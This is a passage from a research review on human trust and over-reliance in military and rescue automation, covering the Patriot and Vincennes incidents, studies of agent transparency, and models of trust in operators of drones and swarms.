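When the robot agreed with them, people kept about 98 per cent of their answers, so they were not changing their minds at random. Those who changed their answers when it disagreed had been less confident at first than those who did not. Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Given that belief, changing an uncertain answer was reasonable, but they had almost no evidence for the belief because nobody ever learned whether the robot had been right.

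These rates are not directly comparable with the cadets' 8 per cent, though they look far worse. Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases in which the robot disagreed with the participant, while some of the wrong advice in the aircraft experiment matched a participant's own wrong answer. People doing the memory task also had no way to check. Holbrook and colleagues emphasise that the task did not resemble real military targeting, was not especially stressful, and needs repeating with trained people.

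People may also resist other kinds of machine advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethics, participants often doubted that a machine could make moral judgements. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Some who agreed with the machine's suggestion gave their own reasons for agreeing. This evidence comes from what participants wrote, and a person who distrusts a computer's morals may still accept its claim that a truck is a missile launcher.

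### Patriot in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to identify false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

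Less than two weeks later, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. According to Hawley, commanders had by then introduced a "second look", which kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby so that they could not fire immediately. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The missile flew towards the false target, and its seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

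Hawley attributes both shootdowns largely to unwarranted trust. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 had made the Army complacent. It then used less experienced crews, gave them less training and relied on automatic operation, although close calls in 1991 and later tests had shown the risk.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. They put off getting most of the feedback from operators until the design was nearly complete. Patriot had already had trouble telling friends from enemies in exercises, and in 2005 a Pentagon advisory panel said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem. Ding doubts that more experienced crews could have greatly reduced the risk, because they had so little time and information with which to overrule the computer.

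The British inquiry supports part of each account. It listed the battery crew's training among the causes, but found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's radio signal automatically, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider picture of aircraft in the area.

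Over-reliance therefore partly explains the loss of the Tornado, because the crew could have waited but the Army had taught them not to. It explains less about the F/A-18, because the officer at headquarters misunderstood what the order would make the batteries do, rather than accepting the computer's advice to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not aborted the missile in flight, which Hawley thought unfair. Hawley also criticised the way the Army develops its systems, so Hawley and Ding disagree less about the causes than about how much crews with better training could have achieved.

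Pilots flying near Patriot did not share its operators' trust in it. Between the two shootdowns, a US F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. No one was injured. Ding quotes a pilot's reaction: "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the new rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

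### The USS *Vincennes* in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and several believed it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded it climbing.

Kahn and colleagues present the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this identification. The official record contradicts them. In a review included in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the Aegis data were accurate but that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify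 types of aircraft, which was a matter for human judgement. The crew misjudged the airliner despite correct data, but Aegis appears not to have given them a correct identification to reject.

Investigators have explained the misjudgement in different ways. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. On this view, crew members expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to match.

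Ding points to the design of Aegis instead. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitudes during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s. Aegis may also have changed the airliner's track number, the label operators used to ask about it, without alerting them. The old number then belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would have been told, accurately, that the aircraft was descending, but that aircraft was not the airliner.

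If that is what happened, the crew believed the computer's answer without realising that the change of number had changed what they were asking. That looks more like over-reliance than rejection. Ding treats the change of number as possible but unproven, and the official investigators could not explain the altitude reports.

It is also unclear how much the altitude mistake mattered. The chairman thought the mistake was unlikely to have determined the captain's decision. The captain had less than five minutes to decide, and the unidentified aircraft was flying towards the ship from an airfield that military aircraft also used and was not answering warnings. The chairman's judgement warrants some caution because he was reviewing the conduct of US forces and placed most of the blame on Iran. But the same review recommended considering a display that showed whether an aircraft was ascending or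 descending, which supports Ding's criticism of the design.

### Training, exposure to failures and slower decisions

The cadets' results give some support for training. However, West Point selects its students, and the researchers could not tell whether military education, AI courses or something else made the difference. In the nine-country survey, people with a little background in AI followed its advice more often than those with almost none, which is a reason to be careful with short introductions to AI.

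After 2003, Hawley reports, the Army taught Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, and added incidents like the shootdowns to their exercises. Similar incidents still happened in later tests, particularly when operators faced situations they had not practised. But the Army had not substantially lengthened the training or kept people in the job long enough to become experts. This is evidence that small additions to an existing course are not enough, but it does not show what longer training might achieve. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It likewise concludes that an organisation's efforts can reduce automation bias without ruling out accidents.

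Operators might also stay alert if they regularly encountered failures in exercises. Lyell and Coiera's finding about aids of varying accuracy is consistent with this, and Hawley recommends training on difficult cases. But practice with failures may also make people reject good advice. If it doubled the detection rate of the reviewer in the earlier example to 60 per cent, but raised false rejections from 5 to 8 per cent, total errors would rise from 33 to about 38. Trainers would therefore need to measure both rates. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes a method that could help. Researchers test people with AI that performs well, moderately and badly, and have found that experts in civilian fields such as healthcare often struggle to recognise AI mistakes and recover from them.

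Holbrook and colleagues suggest slowing decisions down by making people think before they see a recommendation, or by showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such methods reduced over-reliance, but the task was planning healthy meals. In their own drone simulation, people could think for as long as they liked and answered before hearing from the robot, yet most still changed their answers when the robot's answer differed.

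Extra time is more likely to help if it brings new information. A few more seconds would probably have shown the Patriot crew that the Tornado was not flying like a missile. The captain of the *Vincennes* had a harder choice, because the aircraft was closing by five or six miles a minute and the ship's missiles needed enough distance to intercept it. A delay also helps only if the people using it know what will happen when it ends. The "second look" gave Patriot commanders the pause they wanted, but the officer who ended it did not realise that the batteries would then fire automatically.

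## Feedback from the machine to its operators

Much of the new information that makes extra time useful has to come from the machine. The four search aircraft can send at least five kinds of message.

| Kind of message | Example from the launcher search |
|---|---|
| Status | "Aircraft 3: northern slope, battery at 60 per cent" |
| Reason | "Turning back to look at a warm object 11 metres long" |
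| Predicted outcome | "A low pass will take 40 seconds and should give a clear picture" |
| Confidence | "70 per cent chance that the object is a launcher" |
| Out-of-limits warning | "Snow on the ground: no training pictures include snow" |

Confidence estimates and out-of-limits warnings are easy to confuse. A confidence estimate usually comes from the same software that makes the judgement, so the same flaw may affect both. Software that cannot recognise vehicles under snow might report 98 per cent confidence that a valley is empty. An out-of-limits warning is based on a comparison of present conditions with those in which engineers trained and tested the software, regardless of the software's confidence. An operator who saw both messages would know to disregard the confidence estimate.

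### Three levels of transparency

Researchers often sort these messages with a model from the US Army Research Laboratory, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. They adapted it from the engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. Suppose that one of the aircraft wants to descend. Its messages at the three levels might be:

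- **Level 1, state, goal and proposed action:** "Aircraft 2 is at 900 metres over the eastern wood. It proposes to descend to 150 metres to inspect a warm object."
- **Level 2, reasoning and constraints:** "The object is the right length for a launcher, but trees hide half of it. Aircraft 2 is the nearest with enough battery, and its route avoids the village."
- **Level 3, predicted result and uncertainty:** "The descent will probably give a clear picture within 40 seconds. People on the ground have about a 30 per cent chance of hearing the aircraft, or more if the wind drops."

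An operator doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues point out that someone short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. The third level also covers the software's limitations, but a display can include third-level predictions without warning about snow.

### How transparency could produce calibrated trust

*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports tests of displays for a ground robot and for a team of robotic vehicles, in which people calibrated their trust better as transparency increased. The proposed explanation is that messages show operators how well the machine is likely to perform in a given situation, and operators adjust their expectations to match. On this view, transparency should sometimes lower trust, and Chen and colleagues write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency."

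The argument makes three unstated assumptions, one of which is that the message is true. Suppose the software gives the object's length as its reason, but actually relied on tyre tracks that appeared in most of its training pictures of launchers. The operator could measure the object, confirm its length and learn nothing about the software's real weakness.

The operator must also read and understand the message in time. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, analyse what could go wrong with a hypothetical scheduling aid for air traffic controllers. If controllers cannot understand a recommendation quickly enough, they may ignore it or follow it without understanding it. After several such cases, they may stop trying to understand the aid.

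Finally, the message must separate good cases from bad ones. How well it does so depends on how often it accompanies right and wrong advice:

odds that the advice is right, after the message = odds before × (share of right advice with the message ÷ share of wrong advice with the message)

Suppose that 75 per cent of the software's identifications are right, and that a smoke warning accompanies 10 per cent of right identifications and 80 per cent of wrong ones. The chance that an identification is right falls to 27 per cent with a warning and rises to 93 per cent without one. Suppose also that the message "warm object, right length" accompanies 95 per cent of identifications, whether right or wrong. This message leaves the chance at 75 per cent. An operator who finds it convincing and expects 90 per cent of identifications to be right overtrusts the software by 15 percentage points, even though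 the message was true and arrived in time.

Explanations can raise trust without reliably improving decisions, according to earlier research cited in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026).

### Experiments with several uncrewed vehicles

The most encouraging results come from American simulations. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants commanded a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles while software recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. In three of every eight, outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's wishes, made the software wrong. Performance and trust both rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not. Because the software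 was equally reliable at every level, the rise in trust could have been good or bad, so the improvement in performance is better evidence that transparency helped.

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) also compared three transparency conditions, with participants defending a simulated base. According to a summary in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), participants used the software's advice more accurately and trusted it more when transparency was higher, and their workload did not increase.

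Australian researchers, working with their country's defence science agency, have had more mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues report that in a 2021 experiment led by Adella Bhaskara, greater transparency made people agree with the software more, reject less of its wrong advice and become worse at telling right advice from wrong. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, found that greater transparency made people check the advice less but changed neither accuracy nor workload. People checked the advice more, and rejected more wrong advice, when a mission carried a higher risk.

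In the later Australian experiments, students chose between two vehicles for each mission. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and adjust for conditions such as rain along the route. Software recommended one of the two. The less transparent display showed only how much weight the software gave to each factor. The more transparent one also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each factor, with bar charts of its calculations. If the software had not accounted for rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart but still appeared on the map, so students could always find the mistake by comparing the two.

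| Effect of higher transparency | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Trust | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2024 (131 students) | Rose | No clear change | Rose | Fell |
| Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, first experiment (73 students) | Rose | No clear change | Not compared | Not compared |
| Same paper, second experiment (88 students) | Rose | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
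| Same paper, pooled results of up to six experiments | Rose | No clear change | Rose | Fell |

In all of these studies, transparency helped people accept right advice but did not clearly help them reject wrong advice. In the 2024 experiment, 75 per cent of the advice was right. The 64 students who saw no confidence messages accepted 85 per cent of right advice with the less transparent display and 91 per cent with the more transparent one, so under-reliance fell. They rejected 72 and 73 per cent of wrong advice respectively, so over-reliance barely changed. At these rates, the more transparent display would raise the number of correct choices in 100 missions from about 82 to 86.5, almost entirely because students would reject less right advice.

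The gain also looks modest compared with how students did alone. This group chose correctly 84 per cent of the time in 20 practice missions without advice. The practice missions may have been easier or harder than the real ones, but the comparison suggests that the software with the less transparent display helped students little or not at all.

Trust and accuracy did not always rise together. The other 67 students in the 2024 experiment saw confidence messages as well. Transparency made them more accurate, but their trust ratings did not clearly change. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) found that when software supplied information without recommending a choice, more information raised trust and reduced workload but did not improve decisions. An armed force that tested only whether operators liked and trusted such a display would miss this lack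 of improvement.

Transparency may help people catch errors when they already expect some. For *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) varied the software's reliability and told people beforehand how reliable it would be. According to the 2024 summary by Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable software, but not from the more reliable one. This fits Bainbridge's argument that people are less ready for a machine's failures when it rarely fails.

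The pooled analysis should be read with some caution. In the two 2025 experiments, transparency did not significantly improve people's overall ability to tell right advice from wrong. Much of the pooled improvement comes from four earlier experiments, all of which found an improvement, so the pool cannot include Bhaskara's 2021 experiment, in which that ability got worse. The analysis also leaves out American work, and its participants were novices making one decision at a time.

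A larger uncertainty is whether findings about systems that give advice apply to machines that act on their own. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on controlling an industrial plant. Transparency helped operators in the first two, where automation controlled individual components, but no benefit appeared in the third, where automation carried out whole procedures. The search aircraft choose and fly their own routes, so they are more like the automation in the third experiment than like software that recommends a vehicle.

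### Confidence messages and out-of-limits warnings

The 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues also tested confidence directly. The software labelled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and researchers told students that these meant 90 and 60 per cent. The labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, 45 of the 50 highly confident recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 somewhat confident ones.

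Students took the confidence labels into account. They accepted 91 per cent of correct advice when confidence was high and 87 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 64 per cent of wrong advice when confidence was high and 74 per cent when it was lower. Overall, students who saw the labels did no better than those who did not, perhaps because the screen already showed everything they needed to check the advice.

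Showing the software's confidence may help more when people cannot easily check its advice. In a 2006 experiment by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, pilots had to deal with ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Those who saw the software's changing confidence showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. But many pilots adopted a rule of always rejecting low-confidence advice. Applied to the confidence labels in the student experiment, that rule would have rejected 20 wrong recommendations but also 30 right ones.

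The way a display expresses uncertainty can also change decisions. Chen and colleagues reviewed earlier research and recommended ranges or graphics over bare probabilities, which people often misread. For example, a rise in the success rate from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, but it cuts failures from five in 100 to one. They also recommended that military displays show the chance of success rather than of failure, because people take greater risks when they think in terms of losses. That may make operators more cautious, but it would do so by persuasion, since both figures give the same information.

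Showing uncertainty can reduce users' trust in a system. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017) found possible negative effects on trust and usability, while *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found only that trust stopped rising. These results count against uncertainty messages only if the earlier level of trust was justified. Even if it was not, a supplier might prefer to leave the messages out to help sell the system.

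There is much less evidence about warnings that a system is outside its limits. The closest is a medical study by Ventura and colleagues, in which 418 people in the UK judged an AI system's predictions about skin lesions. Each prediction came with a reliability score, based on how closely the software's processing of the picture resembled its processing of training pictures. A picture could receive a cancer score of 98 out of 100 but a reliability score of only 11. Everyone saw the reliability score, so the study cannot show whether it helped. The study varied the introduction participants received. Only one version, which showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction, reliably affected how well people's case-by-case ratings matched the system's performance. This match did not improve over the 15 cases.

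Good warnings are also difficult to build. Larwood and colleagues suggest notifying operators when a system nears the limits of the conditions it was designed for, but note that these limits may be difficult for software to detect. Engineers can write warnings for conditions they anticipate, such as snow, but the software may misclassify a new kind of camouflage as ordinary forest and give no warning. Operators who have received reliable warnings about snow and smoke may take the lack of a warning as a sign that all is well.

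### The costs of more feedback

Chen and colleagues expected extra information to increase workload, but in most of these experiments it didn't. One likely reason is that the Australian bar charts saved students some arithmetic. Students also had up to 30 seconds for each decision and nothing else to do. An operator with four aircraft has less time. If each aircraft sends one message a minute and a full explanation takes 15 seconds to read, reading takes up the whole minute, whereas five-second messages leave 40 seconds for everything else.

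Machines could show explanations only when operators ask for them. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiments, where students asked for the fuller display on 39 per cent of missions in one and 43 per cent in the other. In the first experiment, they asked more often when a mission looked difficult, but not when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Having the choice did not improve accuracy, though in the second experiment it raised trust compared with the simpler display.

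Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, propose that autonomous civilian ships should estimate how busy their remote operators are and adjust the content and timing of their explanations accordingly. This could protect a busy operator from too many messages. But if the software misjudges the operator or the situation, it could also hide a reason when the operator most needs it.

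Radio capacity also limits feedback. Suppose the aircraft share a link that carries 100,000 bits per second. A 200-byte status message takes less than a fiftieth of a second to send, while a 100-kilobyte picture of the warm object takes eight seconds. In the earlier example of a descent, the operator had 12 seconds to stop the aircraft and needed six of them to decide and act. Waiting for the picture would bring the total to 14 seconds, so the best explanation would arrive too late to use.

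Transmitting can also reveal an aircraft's position to an enemy with radio receivers. Fifty of those pictures would take 400 seconds to transmit, while fifty status messages would take less than one. Designers can reduce this exposure by agreeing on short codes before the flight and storing the pictures for review after landing. A one-byte code for "outside tested conditions" takes almost no time to send and may be more useful than a detailed picture that accompanies both correct and incorrect identifications.

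### The IMPACTS model and Autonomous Warrior 2018

Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021), in *IMPACTS*, include feedback in a broader account of how to build trust. Hou and Ho work for Canada's defence research agency and Dunwoody for its air force. The name stands for seven characteristics that they argue a system must have:

- **Intention:** it supports the goals it shares with its users.
- **Measurability:** people can observe its actions and look for patterns in them.
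- **Performance:** it works reliably and predictably.
- **Adaptivity:** it adjusts to changes in the mission, the surroundings and the people using it.
- **Communication:** information passes in both directions.
- **Transparency:** users can understand its reasoning and what it expects to happen.
- **Security:** it resists accidents and attacks.

The list is a sensible guide for designers, but the claim that all seven are necessary is too strong. Soldiers may reasonably trust a mine detector that works well in tests, even if it cannot adapt or explain itself.

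Hou and colleagues used the model to design a decision aid for drone crews, the Authority Pathway for Weapon Engagement. In earlier trials, crews had lost track of the situation while preparing to attack, and their missions had failed. The aid guides a crew through ten steps, from identifying a target to releasing a weapon. A shared display shows which steps are complete, why a step has stalled, and why a commander has refused permission. The software also estimates the harm to civilians and blocks a strike that would break its programmed rules.

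The team tried the decision aid in November 2018 at Autonomous Warrior, a large exercise in Australia, as part of a control system that combined technologies from several countries. Seven military experts watched an experienced operator direct real and simulated vehicles. Over the same period, they also took turns operating the system in a simulation. They rated the whole system for trustworthiness on seven scales. Four of the experts named the decision aid among the system's three greatest strengths, and one called it "the most trustworthy of the whole thing".

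This is useful evidence that experienced people liked the aid, but weak evidence for the model. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not assess each technology separately and tested the model only indirectly. No comparison group used an aid that lacked, say, transparency, so nobody can tell which of the seven characteristics mattered. After the exercise, Hou (2020) published a six-characteristic version of the list in *IMPACT* that dropped security and replaced performance and adaptivity with predictability and agility.

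The experts' praise also concerned feedback about permissions. One valued the aid because it "doesn't let you inadvertently engage before you have permission", which is a good reason to trust it to track permissions. But a crew could complete all ten steps, with every approval correctly displayed, and still attack a grain lorry if the original identification was wrong.

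## Feedback from people to the machine, and the closed loop

When an aircraft reports a warm object, the operator can reply that it is only a tractor. If the aircraft then moves on and reports what it finds next, the two are in a feedback loop, because each responds to what the other reports. Such loops can take anywhere from seconds to months.

### Corrections, permissions and retraining

| Loop | Typical time | What changes |
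|---|---|---|
| Correction within a mission | Seconds or minutes | What the aircraft know, or what they do next |
| New settings or permissions between tasks | Minutes to days | What the aircraft may do without asking |
| Retraining after review | Weeks or months | How the software judges what it sees |

The river-rescue design by Agrawal and colleagues includes all three. A correction begins when a drone's vision software detects a possible victim with enough confidence. The drone raises an alert, starts tracking and sends pictures to the drone commander. The commander confirms the sighting, rejects it or, if branches hide the object, asks for pictures from other heights and angles. The system then passes the answer to the other drones.

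People can correct the drones by giving them information or an order. In a firefighting version of the design, drones are mapping a burning building when firefighters notice smoke at one end. The firefighters add this to the drones' shared knowledge, and the drones make a new plan, in which one searches the windows there with a thermal camera. An order overrides the software's choice. If a drone with a low battery is selecting its own replacement, the operator can stop the selection and assign another drone. Giving information only requires knowing what is happening, while giving an order also requires knowing which drone is best for the job.

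Changing permissions is a form of adjustable autonomy, in which people vary how much a machine may decide for itself. The drones' software checks its permissions before it acts. An operator who lets a drone track possible victims without confirmation can watch how it performs on the next task, then keep or revoke the permission. The operator can also make smaller changes, such as raising the confidence the software needs before it starts tracking or narrowing the range of heights it may choose. Agrawal and colleagues cite earlier research in which frequent changes of autonomy level reduced operators' awareness of the situation and forced them to keep reassessing the machines, which is a reason to make most changes between tasks.

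Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, recommend that teams agree before a mission on what will trigger a change. An unreliable drone flying near civilians should hand control to a person, while a slow rover mapping an empty building might work alone. Teams that form during an emergency have little time to do this, so Webb and Hunt suggest that each field, such as defence or the emergency services, develop a standard approach.

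After a mission, engineers collect the drones' identifications and the responders' answers, use them to retrain the vision software, and install the new version for later missions. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this could reduce false alarms and missed victims. They had not yet built these interactions into their working system, so they describe how the loops could operate but do not show how well they would work.

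Retraining on people's answers has two weaknesses. Responders comment only on objects that the software has flagged, so engineers have to search the stored video for victims it missed. People's answers can also be wrong. The reviewer in the earlier example would supply 33 wrong labels in 400. Retraining on those labels could make the next version repeat the reviewer's mistakes as well as the software's own.

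### How the closed loop settles or spirals

These loops also affect trust. The machine's performance changes the operator's trust, which changes how often the operator intervenes, and those interventions change the machine's performance. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models a similar cycle, in which a robot's successes and failures change people's trust and therefore their willingness to work with it.

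A simple constructed rule shows what can happen. Let T be an operator's trust on a scale from 0 to 100:

after a success: new T = 0.9T + 10

after a failure: new T = 0.7T

Under this rule, the operator's trust falls faster than it rises. Starting from 50, three successes raise it to 55, 59.5 and 63.6. One failure then lowers it to 44.5, below where it began, and it takes four more successes to return to 63.6.

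Over many missions, trust moves up and down around an average that depends on p, the share of missions the operator sees succeed:

average trust = 100p ÷ (3 − 2p)

If the operator sees 90 per cent of missions succeed, trust averages 75. If T represents the success rate the operator expects, this average is 15 points too low, even though the operator has seen every result, because trust reacts more strongly to failures than to successes. If a failure lowered trust only to 0.9T, average trust would equal the success rate. The stronger reaction may still be sensible when failures can kill people, but T then measures the operator's willingness to take a risk, not the success rate the operator expects.

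Now suppose that the operator's behaviour affects either the aircraft's success rate or how many failures the operator notices.

| What the operator does | Real success rate | Success rate the operator sees | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the aircraft alone over open ground and checks every result | 90% | 90% | 75 |
| Constantly steers the same aircraft by hand over open ground | 60% | 60% | 33 |
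| Leaves the aircraft alone over trees and notices one failure in five | 50% | 90% | 75 |

The second row could result from a spiral into needless intervention. After a couple of early failures, the operator starts steering by hand, which makes the aircraft perform worse. The operator blames the aircraft and steers even more. The third row shows neglect. This operator trusts the aircraft as much as the operator in the first row, although the aircraft fail five times as often. High trust gives the operator little reason to check more, so the failures remain hidden.

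The loop can also settle near good calibration. An operator who checks every result at first would find few misses over open ground and many over trees. Under the asymmetric rule, trust would average 75 in the open and 25 over trees. Both figures are too low, but the operator would know where to check most. Checks that catch misses would then improve the results over trees. This works only if the operator sees the failures and their interventions help.

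Operators must also judge correctly whether they or the aircraft caused a result. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-Confidence Dynamics* (Yuh and Jain, 2021) builds on the theory that people attribute successes and failures either to themselves or to the automation. An operator who takes credit for every success while steering and blames the aircraft for every failure gives it no chance to regain trust. Conversely, an operator who catches most of the misses over trees may conclude from the good results that the aircraft no longer need checking.

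Research on swarms, large groups of simple robots that coordinate by local rules, shows that frequent intervention can do harm, because a swarm may need time to settle after a command. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* calls the benefit of waiting before sending another command "neglect benevolence". In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) found evidence of this benefit in a simulated search, where operators used two different but equally successful strategies to take advantage of it.

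Waiting too long also hurts performance. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) describes "neglect tolerance", a measure of how a robot's performance declines while nobody attends to it. The right amount of control depends on the surroundings. According to research summarised in *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), swarms needed an operator's help among many obstacles and narrow passages, but too much control kept their own software from working, and performance fell.

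In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people performed better and had a lower workload when they gave a helper robot task-level commands than when they steered it directly. Participants still wanted the option to steer it themselves, which would give them finer control if, for example, the swarm split.

Operators may also misjudge how well a swarm is doing. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020) found in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* that people searching for targets with a swarm tended to base decisions on its physical characteristics, because they could not clearly see its performance. In *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* (2025), which reports 20 trials with an automated cloakroom, performance and reliability affected trust more than the swarm's motion did. A likely explanation is that people using a cloakroom can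 tell whether it has worked, while a search operator often cannot tell an empty valley from one where the swarm has missed a launcher.

### Williams and colleagues' model of trust

Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, fitted a more detailed version of this kind of rule to data from real people:

next trust = A × current trust + B × current performance + G

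A sets how much of the current trust carries over, B sets how strongly trust responds to performance, and G adds a steady upward or downward push. Each has one value when performance is good and another when it is poor, so trust can rise and fall at different rates. Other settings keep trust between 0 and 100. The constructed rule is a simpler case, with A at 0.9 after a success and 0.7 after a failure.

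The researchers recruited 51 unpaid participants to supervise a simulated swarm searching for 30 survivors in a square 50 kilometres across. The swarm flew in a ring, and participants could set its radius between 1 and 10 kilometres. A wider ring moved faster but was worse at confirming survivors. Fuel limited the time available. Participants could also earn points by doing subtractions in a chat box, which gave them a reason to look away from the swarm.

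Before each session, participants completed a 14-question trust survey, which set their starting trust. During the search they reported whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and each rise or fall counted as five points. The simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds. The software recorded an intervention whenever someone changed the radius by more than a set amount. After a one-minute practice, each person completed two full sessions. The researchers fitted the models to data from the first session and tested them on data from the second.

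The researchers compared a separate model for each individual, one model for the whole population, and models for three clusters of similar people, which they called ambivalent (59 per cent of people), pessimistic (33 per cent) and optimistic (8 per cent). The pessimistic cluster lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, while the optimistic cluster did the reverse. The ambivalent cluster lay between them, but its B was nearly three times as large for poor performance as for good. Trust that falls faster than it rises therefore seems common but not universal.

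For each model, Williams and colleagues reported the largest prediction error for any person in the second session. The population model did worst, and two of the three cluster models, the pessimistic and optimistic ones, beat the individual models. The researchers think the individual models fitted each person's first session too closely. If so, a machine might predict a new operator's trust better by identifying their cluster than by learning about them from scratch.

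This conclusion is tentative. The percentages match clusters of 29, 16 and four people, which total 49, not 51. If the researchers tested each cluster model only on its own members, the largest error among four people would tend to be smaller than the largest among 49, even if the model were no better. The pessimistic model also has a negative B for both good and poor performance, so better performance within each range lowers its predicted trust, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these people's trust followed performance.

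The performance measure is also a problem because it compares the rate at which the swarm has recently found survivors with a benchmark based on the whole session. A swarm that has found almost everyone has few survivors left to find, so it could score poorly near the end of an excellent search.

The model includes an equation linking trust to interventions, but the paper does not report how well trust predicted them. The study therefore provides evidence about how performance affects trust, but not about the rest of the loop.

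### Systems that estimate trust and adapt to it

If a machine could estimate its user's trust during a mission, it might detect a spiral early. Asking the user is not practical, and Webb and Hunt rule out pop-up surveys in dangerous missions, so they look for signs of trust in the user's behaviour. In an experiment they describe, 22 people each worked with two mobile robots. In one condition, the researchers deliberately interrupted communication with the robots. One participant said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most.

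In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), Akash, McMahon and colleagues at Purdue University built a display that adapts to estimated trust. They gave online volunteers a simulated mission to search 15 buildings as fast as possible. A robot surveyed each building and recommended light or heavy armour. A search in light armour took three seconds, but if gunmen were inside, an injury added 20 seconds. A search in heavy armour always took seven seconds and prevented injury. The volunteers did not know that the robot was right 70 per cent of the time.

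The display had three levels of transparency. The lowest showed only the robot's finding and recommendation, the middle added a danger reading, and the highest added seven thermal images to these. Akash and colleagues used data from 196 people to build a model that estimates trust from whether a person follows the advice, and workload from how long they take to respond. Software then used these estimates to choose the transparency level for each building.

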